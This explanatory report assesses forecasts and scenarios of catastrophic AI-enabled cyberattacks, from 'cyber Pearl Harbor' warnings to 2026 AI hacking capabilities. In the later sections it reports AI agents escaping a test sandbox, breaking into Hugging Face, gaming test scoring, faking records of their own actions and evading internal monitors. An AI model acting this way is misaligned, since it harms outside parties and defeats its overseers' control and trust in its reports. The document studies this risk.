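# Forecasts and Scenarios of Catastrophic AI-Enabled Cyberattacks

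## What counts as a catastrophic cyberattack?

A catastrophic cyberattack is an attack through computers that causes at least about $100 billion in damage or kills people in large numbers. None has happened. The costliest cyberattack so far, NotPetya in 2017, did perhaps a tenth of that damage. Officials and security writers have warned of a catastrophic attack since the early 1990s, often calling it a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise digital attack that cripples a country. In 2026 AI systems became much better at breaking into software, which gave these warnings a new basis. The people who make them disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic, and many apparent predictions are weaker claims, such as stories about what could happen.

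### From a software flaw to damage

Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that an attacker can use. For example, a program might not check how much data a user sends it, so the excess overwrites memory that controls what the machine does next. A vulnerability does no harm by itself. An attacker still has to write an exploit, the code or technique that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. In this example, the exploit is a message whose excess bytes make the machine run the attacker's commands. Writing exploits takes different skills from finding vulnerabilities, and until early 2026 AI systems were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them.

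A single exploit seldom gives an attacker all the access they need. An exploit for a web browser, for example, may leave the attacker confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off area with no access to the rest of the machine. Attackers therefore chain exploits together until they have the privileges they want. Then they run the payload, the part that does the harm by encrypting files, wiping disks or copying out secrets. The software's maker can patch a flaw only after learning of it (until then it is a "zero-day"), and customers may take a long time to install the patch. Attackers can also log in with a stolen password instead of exploiting a flaw.

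*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines an "elite exploit" as one that needs no action by the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti work at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. They consider an elite exploit the hardest part of building a destructive worm, which is malicious software that spreads by itself from machine to machine. An attack by such a worm is a clear case of a systemic event, a single incident that hits many organisations at once through something they share.

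Operational technology refers to computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches, unlike the ordinary computers discussed so far, which store and move data. An attack on it can hurt people or break equipment, and backups can't restore broken equipment. These systems often stay in service for decades, and their owners patch them late because patching may mean stopping the plant. But plants differ from one another, so an attacker who wants a particular physical effect usually has to learn how that plant works, and engineers often have mechanical safety devices and manual controls to fall back on. Halstead and Righetti write that an attack on critical infrastructure requires a much broader set of abilities than a data-destroying worm does. In practice, the two kinds of computer are also connected. Intruders can reach the control system through the office network,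 and a company may halt its physical operations just because the office computers are down.

### A scale for losses

Each step on the scale below is ten times the one before. The figures are rough and in the dollars of the time.

| Loss | A disaster of about that size | A cyberattack of about that size, as Halstead and Righetti estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Eruption of Mount St Helens, 1980 (57 deaths) | WannaCry, 2017 |
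| $10 billion | Camp Fire in California, 2018 (about $16 billion; 85 deaths) | NotPetya, 2017 |
| $100 billion | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 (about $125 billion; more than 1,000 deaths) | None so far; plausible for worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms |
| $1 trillion | COVID-19 pandemic (more than $2 trillion of world output lost in 2020; millions of deaths) | None |

A loss of $100 billion is about a third of one per cent of annual US GDP. A rich country can absorb that, though not easily if the loss falls on hospitals, banks and power companies within a few days. The table also shows that deaths are only loosely related to financial losses. A worm that wipes office computers could cost as much as Hurricane Katrina and kill few people, while an attack on a chemical plant could kill hundreds and do far less financial damage.

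Damage figures also depend on which losses they include. Halstead and Righetti count lost revenue, reduced consumption, repair costs and costs to insurers, but not effects on health or geopolitics. They found many published damage figures for past worms unreliable, so even the two historical entries in the right-hand column are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

Attacks at the top of the scale get so much attention because of their expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the same as a certain $1 billion attack every year. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events can make up most of the total, and the danger from these rare events is called tail risk. If nine years of a decade bring one $1 billion attack each and the tenth brings a $100 billion attack,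 the tenth year accounts for more than 90% of the decade's losses. Anyone who studied only the first nine years would have badly underestimated the danger.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

Legislators have set a relatively low threshold for catastrophe, which the 1980 eruption of Mount St Helens would just meet in both deaths and property damage. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the AI models trained with the most computing power will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

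The California definition is narrower than its figures alone would make it, because it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or has escaped the control of its developer or user. It would seem to exclude a worm that a criminal wrote using a model as a coding assistant and then released himself, however much damage it did.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The state has since changed this to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider alignment with California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's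 alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a monetary threshold more than a hundred times higher. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests each model for abilities that could lead to harm on that scale, and sorts them into two levels. A model is at the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is at the "Critical" level if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both levels describe what a model can do, so a model could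 remain at Critical for years without anyone suffering a loss.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets no numerical threshold for a catastrophe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The policy does not cover cyber risk, as Halstead and Righetti point out, but a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 does. Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe".

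GovAI's threshold for a catastrophic attack is $100 billion, just under OpenAI's. Matthew van der Merwe estimated what an attack on the US power grid would have to do to reach that scale in a July 2026 study. According to the summary in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* list, it would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. The $100 billion threshold seems more useful for judging forecasts than California's $1 billion. Attacks have already reached $1 billion, so someone who predicts a "catastrophe" by California's threshold may be predicting another attack like WannaCry.

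### Scenarios, exercises, loss estimates and forecasts

A scenario is a description of a course of events. It does not include a probability, even when it has a date and a dollar figure. The fact that the events have not happened is not an argument against the scenario. A critic has to show that some step could not work, for example because the attackers would need the same exploit to run on machines that have no software in common.

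In an exercise, officials or company staff act out their response to a scripted attack. The attack succeeds because the organisers decided it would, so the result is evidence about the defenders but little evidence about whether anyone could mount such an attack. If the same people coped far better or far worse in a real incident, that would show the exercise was misleading.

A loss estimate describes how much an attack would cost if it happened, so it can be accurate even if the attack never occurs. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and Halstead and Righetti's worst case is an estimate of what it might have cost otherwise. Such an estimate can be wrong about the number of machines affected, the days of lost work or the speed of recovery, and a comparable event with very different losses would be strong evidence against it.

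Only a forecast is a claim about whether an event will happen by a stated date, or how probable it is. A yes-or-no prediction can be checked once the date passes. A probability is harder to check, because a 5% forecast is not refuted if the event occurs or proved right if it doesn't. The usual method is to gather many forecasts and see whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Nobody can do that for catastrophic cyberattacks, because there have been none. Forecasts of them can be judged only against the forecasters' record on smaller events and the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past.

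Some forecasts are also conditional. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents how likely a $10 billion worm would be in 2026 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. When they published in July, they judged that the condition had not been met. If it stays unmet, the year's events cannot show whether the forecasts were accurate.

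### AI hacking ability in late 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that it found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Two months later the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. The count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of the model at the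 time, and heavier searching may explain much of the rise. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Tom Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute's tests could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

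Part of that doubt had gone by September, when OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a test on 20 recent flaws in a browser component, during which GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days. Working with experts, it also built a complete exploit chain against a hardened browser, from an opened web file to commands on the host machine. Because the victim's browser has to open the file, that chain is not an elite exploit in GovAI's sense. Developers have restricted access to the strongest versions of these abilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September but opened its advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow (*Safety overview*, 2026). The safeguards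 are imperfect. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get round them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests. Restricting access also works only if nobody releases an equally able model for anyone to download and modify. Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model released in that form would give lone hackers elite exploits.

### How AI could change the risk

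"Uplift" usually means how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. It can make already dangerous attackers more dangerous. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five tiers. The top tier has about five states, including the United States, China and Russia, and the second has 10 to 50 less capable states. Top-tier states can already develop elite exploits, so AI help with that task may change little for them. Help with the rest of an operation could matter more, especially for a second-tier state that wants to attack power or water systems but lacks enough specialists.

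AI could also increase the number of attackers. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents estimated that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. If a quarter of them could develop elite exploits, 2,500 to 25,000 people would have an ability that mainly states have now. Most would never use it to wreck computers at random, but from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better security, which an AI able to write elite exploits would partly undo. Deterrence is also weaker against thousands of unknown individuals than against a handful of governments.

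The remaining possibility is an attack that no person ordered. OpenAI now plans for this separately from misuse. During a hacking test, its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and built a decoy test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation. Without its production safeguards, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on one kind of test, but OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. The record of human attackers is little help in judging this risk, because it reflects human motives and fears that may not apply to an agent that breaks into a system to finish a task.

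## What became of earlier "cyber Pearl Harbor" warnings?

No cyber Pearl Harbor has followed the warnings that began in 1991. Few were strictly wrong, because nearly all claimed only that an attack could happen and gave no date. The main exception is a survey in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*, in which about nine in ten respondents thought a catastrophic cyber event was at least somewhat likely within two years. None occurred in that period.

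### The warnings from 1991 to 2019

The security consultant Winn Schwartau coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying to Congress in 1991, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's profile *Winn Schwartau*. He argued that government and business computers were so poorly protected that such an attack was waiting to happen. Authorized break-in attempts could test his claim about protection, but nobody could check his prediction of an attack because he gave no date, attacker or amount of damage. The profile, which is promotional, also credits him with foreseeing mass identity theft, espionage and hacking by states, all of which became common.

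Later speakers described the attack more vividly. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, collected many of their predictions in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011). In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler said that terrorists or hostile states could shut down the entire US banking system from abroad. He quoted a former intelligence official who claimed he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. Senator Sam Nunn speculated about an electronic Pearl Harbor in 1996, and in 2000 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Information Time Bomb* noted how often people repeated the phrase. The technical accounts were often thin. Government Executive (1997) suggested that an attacker might black out Detroit by guessing a password at the electric company and telling its computer to flip the city's "off" switch. Cities don't have a single "off" switch, and the story omits the hard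 part, learning how a particular utility's equipment works.

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and Robert Knake gave the most extreme warning in their 2010 book *Cyber War*. In their scenario, as Lawson summarises it, a cyberattack destroys or seriously disrupts all US infrastructure within fifteen minutes and kills thousands of people. They gave no date for the attack, so critics can only question whether its steps are plausible. The least plausible step seems to be the preparation, because the attackers would need working access to a great many different systems at once without anyone noticing beforehand.

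Leon Panetta did more than anyone to bring the phrase into official use. In 2011, when he was director of the CIA, he told senators considering him for Secretary of Defense that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack", as quoted in *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* He named the power grid and the security and financial systems as targets. In October 2012, as Secretary of Defense, he spoke of "physical destruction and the loss of life", as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reported. In 2019, years after leaving office, he warned again of attacks that would cost lives and paralyse the country. Because he had said in 2011 only that such an attack "could very well" come, nothing that happened in those eight years could prove him wrong. David Perera was already tired of the phrase by June 2012. In *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012), he pointed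 out how easily Senator Lindsey Graham had led Panetta into agreeing that the country faced one.

Some people said the disaster had already happened. Amit Yoran, a former head of cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, claimed that a "cyber-9/11" had taken place, but too slowly for anyone to see it. His evidence included the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which knocked websites offline. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared them to a nuclear explosion, while a scientist at the NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn called their immediate effects "minimal" or "nonexistent". If the attacks on Estonia count as a cyber Pearl Harbor, the warnings came true, but the attacks were much milder than what Panetta described.

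Most speakers meant something like Panetta's version. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the metaphor through American debate from its appearance in 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 election. They found that its meaning stayed largely stable, and that it referred to catastrophic physical effects from attacks on critical infrastructure. Government officials were the main source of the warnings, and news media passed them on uncritically. The warnings were often vague about who would attack and often lacked supporting evidence. Officials may have had secret evidence that an analysis of public speech would miss, but they gave the public little to check. Not all officials agreed with the warnings. In a summary of the study for the defence news site C4ISRNET, Lawson and Middleton recall that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence,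 told Congress before the 2016 operations that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

### What the exercises assumed

In the 1990s RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, ran a series of exercises called "The Day After... in Cyberspace", named after a 1983 television film about nuclear war. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes one of the better-known studies, which RAND published in 1996, in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. RAND's organisers assumed Iran could do this and wanted to know which security research DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should fund. The exercise was a sensible way to find out what informed people would wish they had funded, but it gave no information about how likely the attack was.

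The United States is at war with Iran in 2026, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This is rough evidence against RAND's choice of Iran as the attacker. It is weaker evidence about China or Russia, which have much stronger hackers.

Eligible Receiver 97 came closer to a real attack. A National Security Agency team of about 30 to 35 people played the attackers, breaking into real military networks but only simulating attacks on civilian infrastructure. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, said in 1998 that the Pentagon hadn't let the team take down the country's power system, "but we made them prove that they knew how to do it".

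George Smith was unconvinced. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998), he noted that the Pentagon refused to publish this proof. He also criticized one step whose details were known. The team supposed that it could overload the 911 emergency system by sending out a mass email saying the number had failed, because everyone who read it would panic and call 911. Smith replied that people would expect to hear such news on television, that internet users already knew about hoaxes, and that many of the people who relied most on 911 had no internet connection. The exercise therefore seems to have been good evidence that the Pentagon's own networks were weak, but poor evidence about the power grid or the public.

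Smith also examined the claim, often repeated with the warnings, that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Defense Information Systems Agency had received about 500 reports and multiplied them by 500 because it believed that victims reported only one in 500 intrusions. Kevin Ziese, who had led the investigation of a well-known Air Force break-in, called the result bogus, partly because the reports included user mistakes and harmless probes. Smith also saw a conflict of interest. A January 1997 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended immediately spending $580 million on computer security research. One of its main authors was an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security.

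CNN televised the third exercise, Cyber ShockWave, in February 2010. Former senior officials played the president's advisers in a scenario where a worm spreads among mobile phones and eventually seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The organisers wrote the link between phones and infrastructure into the scenario, so the exercise didn't test whether a phone worm could really do this. The broadcast was useful for showing how experienced officials argued over their options, but viewers may easily have mistaken it for a demonstration of the threat.

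### A warning with a deadline

On 18 January 2023 the World Economic Forum announced that 93% of cybersecurity experts and 86% of business leaders believed a catastrophic cyber event was "likely in the next two years" (*Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’*, 2023). The announcement made the finding sound firmer than it was. The Forum had asked respondents how likely it was that geopolitical instability would lead to a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" in that time, and the percentages combine those who answered "moderately likely" with those who answered "very likely". In each group, between 41% and 47% chose "very likely", and about as many chose "moderately likely". The only other answer in the published results is "not very likely".

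A respondent who put the chance at 30% could honestly have ticked "moderately likely", and the Forum would have counted them among those who thought a catastrophe "likely". The question also gave no threshold for a catastrophe, so one respondent may have imagined a national blackout and another a month of severe ransomware attacks.

The sample was also small. The press release refers to surveys, workshops and interviews with "over 300 experts", but the survey had 117 responses, from 32 countries. The Forum and its partner Accenture sent it to Accenture's client contacts and the Forum's own networks, so the sample was not random. Another answer suggests that respondents were not thinking precisely. Only 43% of leaders thought a cyberattack was likely to materially affect their own organisation within the same two years. Someone could expect a far-reaching catastrophe that misses their own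 organisation, but it would be odd for so many people to expect that.

The deadline passed in January 2025 without an attack that cost anything like $100 billion or killed people in large numbers. The widest computer failure of the period, in July 2024, came from a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike. The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted payments to American hospitals and pharmacies for weeks, but criminals did it for money, and it fell well short of the survey's threshold. On any strict reading of the question, the respondents who answered "very likely" were wrong. They were all predicting the same event, so this should count as one error rather than dozens of independent ones.

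### Are the warnings harmful?

A recent warning also includes a timeframe. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack, which they expect within 6 to 12 months. Lawson responded five days later that the companies were repeating an old script, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. News media then treat the worry of serious people as evidence of the threat. Lawson argues that such exercises can serve as marketing, and that these are aimed at Congress.

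The AI companies' warnings do resemble the earlier ones, and a company that sells AI has reasons to influence the laws that will govern it. But that motive doesn't make the warnings false. The companies also have a kind of evidence that Toffler and Clarke lacked, because in tests their models have found and exploited previously unknown flaws. Lawson's history is a good reason to ask the companies for details and record the deadlines for their predictions, but it can't show whether they are right.

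Lawson also argues more broadly that frightening people about the wrong kind of attack leaves them vulnerable to the kind that comes. Russia's operations in 2016 relied on stolen emails and propaganda, and damaged no infrastructure. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line" around its infrastructure, which its opponents went around. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), Lawson makes a similar argument about 2001, when he thinks fear of cyber and biological terrorism distracted officials from the threat that mattered. According to Center for Inquiry (2006), the National Infrastructure Protection Center had to fight terrorists and hackers from the same budget, and it spent all its increases in counterterrorism money on hiring FBI agents for hacker cases. If that is right, fear of cyberattacks diverted money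 from fighting other terrorism. It doesn't follow that the money would otherwise have stopped the September 11 attacks, or that officials less worried about power stations would have protected a political party's email.

The same concern has come up in Britain. In late 2024, a British minister, Pat McFadden, warned that Russia could cripple the country with cyberattacks. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* responded that ever-stronger language distracts from more urgent and practical work.

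In 2011 Lawson had also argued that talk of war encourages military solutions to what is mostly crime and spying. He saw the creation of US Cyber Command as the most significant result of such talk so far. He feared that the command would push other countries to militarise the internet, that its attacks would harm bystanders or the United States itself, and that a cyberattack could provoke a physical attack in return. These worries are reasonable. But the armed forces had their own reasons to want such a command, and it's hard to say how much the warnings contributed to its creation.

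His best evidence is that most people don't panic in disasters. In the 1920s, military theorists argued that modern cities were so interdependent that bombing would paralyse them and break their people's will. Bombers destroyed many cities in the Second World War, yet most of the survivors neither panicked nor gave up, even in Hiroshima. Later research on disasters found the same pattern. When a blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days in 2003, New Yorkers directed traffic themselves. Planners who expect panic may do harm by concentrating control in officials' hands, because neighbours and local organisations usually do much of the rescuing.

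This argument undermines stories in which society collapses, but it does not rule out a catastrophic attack. Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that a cyberattack could disrupt infrastructure on a mass scale, and asks only how people would respond. Hurricane Katrina, as he notes, did not bring down the American economy, but it did more than $100 billion in damage.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

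People who gave these warnings can reply that they were urging governments to act. In June 1998, CIA director George Tenet told the Senate that information warfare could deal the country a crippling blow "if we do not take strong measures to counter it", in the words of the hearing's summary, *Cyber Attack* (1998). If the government took strong measures, the absence of a crippling blow doesn't count against him. Other warnings were openly precautionary. *Defensive Information Warfare* admitted that no one had found a "smoking keyboard" to prove the threat, but argued for acting anyway because attackers had the means, the motives and the opportunity. That argument can justify spending on defence without establishing how probable an attack is.

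Defenders of any failed warning can say that it prompted the work that prevented the disaster. The Y2K bug shows how hard this claim is to test, even in a favourable case. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs clearly prevented some failures, because testers had found real faults. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the fear was excessive. People still disagree about how much the repairs mattered, even though the fault was known, the date was fixed and the results could be compared with those in less prepared countries. The claim is harder to test for cyberattacks, because they have no fixed date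 and attackers can look for another way in after each repair.

Better defences probably helped, since lone hackers released fewer large worms after 2005 as security improved. It is less clear that warnings led to the improvement, because defenders also learned a lot from real break-ins. In 1994 two young British hackers got into computers at Rome Labs, an Air Force research centre in New York State. They did little damage, but the Air Force scientists who dealt with them wrote a set of tools for handling intrusions and later left to sell them commercially. Smith describes the tools as the most valuable result of the affair.

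A 2013 history of cyber conflict from the Atlantic Council argued that defenders had made little progress in decades and faced largely the same problems as the previous generation. If so, it is hard to credit the warnings with preventing disaster, because something other than good defence kept the worst attacks from happening. The most likely explanations are that few attackers were able to mount such attacks, and that those who could saw no advantage in doing so.

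The warnings also seem more accurate if smaller events count. Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya spread across the world within days. People who had warned about power grids and fast-moving worms were right about the kinds of attack, but the attacks were far smaller than they had described. How much credit they deserve depends on whether such attacks could have grown much larger, or whether something about cyberattacks keeps them small.

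Finally, most of the record comes from peacetime. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that in the relative calm since the Cold War, cyberattacks have often worked as a safety valve by letting leaders respond without killing anyone. It also argues that the same tools could make misjudgement and escalation more likely in an acute crisis. Several of the warnings were about an enemy striking in such a crisis. The war with Iran is one test of those warnings, but against a second-rank opponent. The United States has not fought China or Russia directly in these decades, so the record is weak evidence about what either would attempt in a war.

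## What do today's scenarios say AI-enabled attackers could do?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't explain how, and other company leaders' warnings give similarly little detail. Researchers have written scenarios that describe more of the steps, but in the most detailed ones the harm falls on rival AI companies or comes from a system that its victims installed themselves.

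### Amodei's swarm

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026 to argue that AI companies should slow down. His two reasons are that AI has been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks that more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe if they were equally misaligned, meaning as ready to pursue goals their developer never gave them.

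The catastrophe he describes is a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls and that the computers' owners find hard to clear out. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards. He doesn't show how he reached the figure. Even $200 billion would be about twenty times the cost of NotPetya.

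The 6 to 12 months he gave end between March and September 2027. Like Panetta, he won't be wrong if nothing has happened by then, because he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this. To check the claim, someone would have to put the newest agents into isolated copies of many different networks and measure how far they spread and how long they stayed in them.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

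OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can exploit software vulnerabilities. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that the models found an unknown vulnerability in the infrastructure isolating the test, used it to reach the wider internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model of roughly the same scale.

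METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and tried several ways to manipulate or bypass the test's scoring. Some risked their own scores on experiments because the results might help the group. The agents also faked some of the records of their own actions.

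Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had also earlier taken over a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but the wiki was so old that it accepted edits through the kind of web request they could make. They left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities, trading answers and tips for escaping their test environments. Researchers have since found at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents used in this way.

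They also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages aimed at RubyGems, a widely used library of code, in May. This seems the most worrying of the smaller incidents, because programmers build such packages into their own products, and a malicious one can reach organisations that the attacker did not attack directly.

Together these incidents are strong evidence for the first part of Amodei's scenario. Agents have escaped confinement, organised themselves in the hundreds and attacked an outside company without anyone asking them to. But the agents broke into only one company, so the incidents are much weaker evidence for the catastrophic part of the scenario, in which agents hijack millions of machines and keep them while the owners try to get them back.

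It's also unclear why a swarm would try to take over the whole internet. The agents in the ExploitGym test put much of their effort into raising their scores, which didn't require taking over home routers. One possible reason is that extra computing power helps with almost any goal, so agents with a hard enough task might keep taking over machines. Amodei doesn't make this argument, but his scenario depends on something like it.

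The most important assumption is that future agents will be as misaligned as these were. The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's decoy test, but Amodei notes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that fixes the behaviour it has seen may not prevent new forms of it.

### Could agents take over the internet?

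Three days after the essay appeared, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected security professionals' objections to it.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called an AI swarm's need for computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the hijacked machines do simple work, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and the hardware to run them. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch them and cut them off, while an attacker who uses a model that anyone can download has to pay for the hardware.

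This is a good argument against a swarm that needs AI to run every machine it hijacks. But the agents could write an ordinary worm that spreads by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did without AI. They would then need a lot of computing power only while preparing the attack. Being able to stop the agents also helps only if someone does it in time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own test, where the company could presumably have stopped them at any moment, but they still got through.

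Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify objected that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover expensive and nearly impossible. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. The objection seems right about Amodei's literal claim, since no exploit works on everything. It does less to refute his damage figure, because an attacker could do great harm without taking over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Madduluri thinks persistent swarms of agents could already do "many billions" in damage, which is still well below hundreds of billions.

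Greg Notch of Expel, also a security company, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how the idea becomes reality. Amodei would need to fill in at least four steps:

- The agents get free of their developer, or find computing power that nobody will cut off.
- They develop exploits for enough different kinds of system.
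- They keep the machines after defenders start patching and reinstalling.
- They turn control of the machines into losses.

There is some evidence for the first two. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence says that in a number of cases, malicious users who ran into Claude's safeguards switched to open-source models, which no company can shut off. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat, read private messages and spread to the victim's contacts without a click. However, the worm targeted only one service, and people directed the work.

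The last two steps have much less support. Defenders are practiced at removing malware, and a swarm would have to beat them on millions of machines at once. Merely controlling the machines also costs the victims little, since a computer in a botnet often keeps working normally. To cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the swarm would have to wipe the machines, which would destroy its own botnet, or use them to knock out services that many businesses depend on.

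Sabin also notes that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous activity, for the hacking test. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could make the public version do. But that is little reassurance about Amodei's scenario, in which agents attack without being told to. Companies will keep testing their strongest models with the filters off because they need to know what the models can do, and another escape could easily start during such a test.

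Amodei has a commercial interest, and so do firms such as Doppel, which sell protection against attacks like these. The critics have the stronger argument about the internet takeover as Amodei describes it, but several of them expect a smaller version of it.

### What the rehearsals assume

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke of a "world-shaking cyberattack" in April 2026. Like "cyber Pearl Harbor", the phrase describes how bad an attack would be but doesn't identify an attacker or a method. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman wrote that he agreed companies "need to pace the frontier" and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI. He was agreeing with Amodei's remedy, and his reply, as Franzen quotes it, doesn't mention a botnet, a deadline or a damage figure.

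The AI companies' "day after" planning, which Curi reported on 9 October, has a similar deadline. The companies imagine people losing access to financial services or the internet, "or even power and water", according to the extract that Lawson quotes. These outcomes could range from a day without card payments, which would be a nuisance for most people, to a month without running water in several cities, which could kill many. Because the scenario has no stated duration or number of people affected, almost any serious outage between April and October 2027 could count as the event the companies expected.

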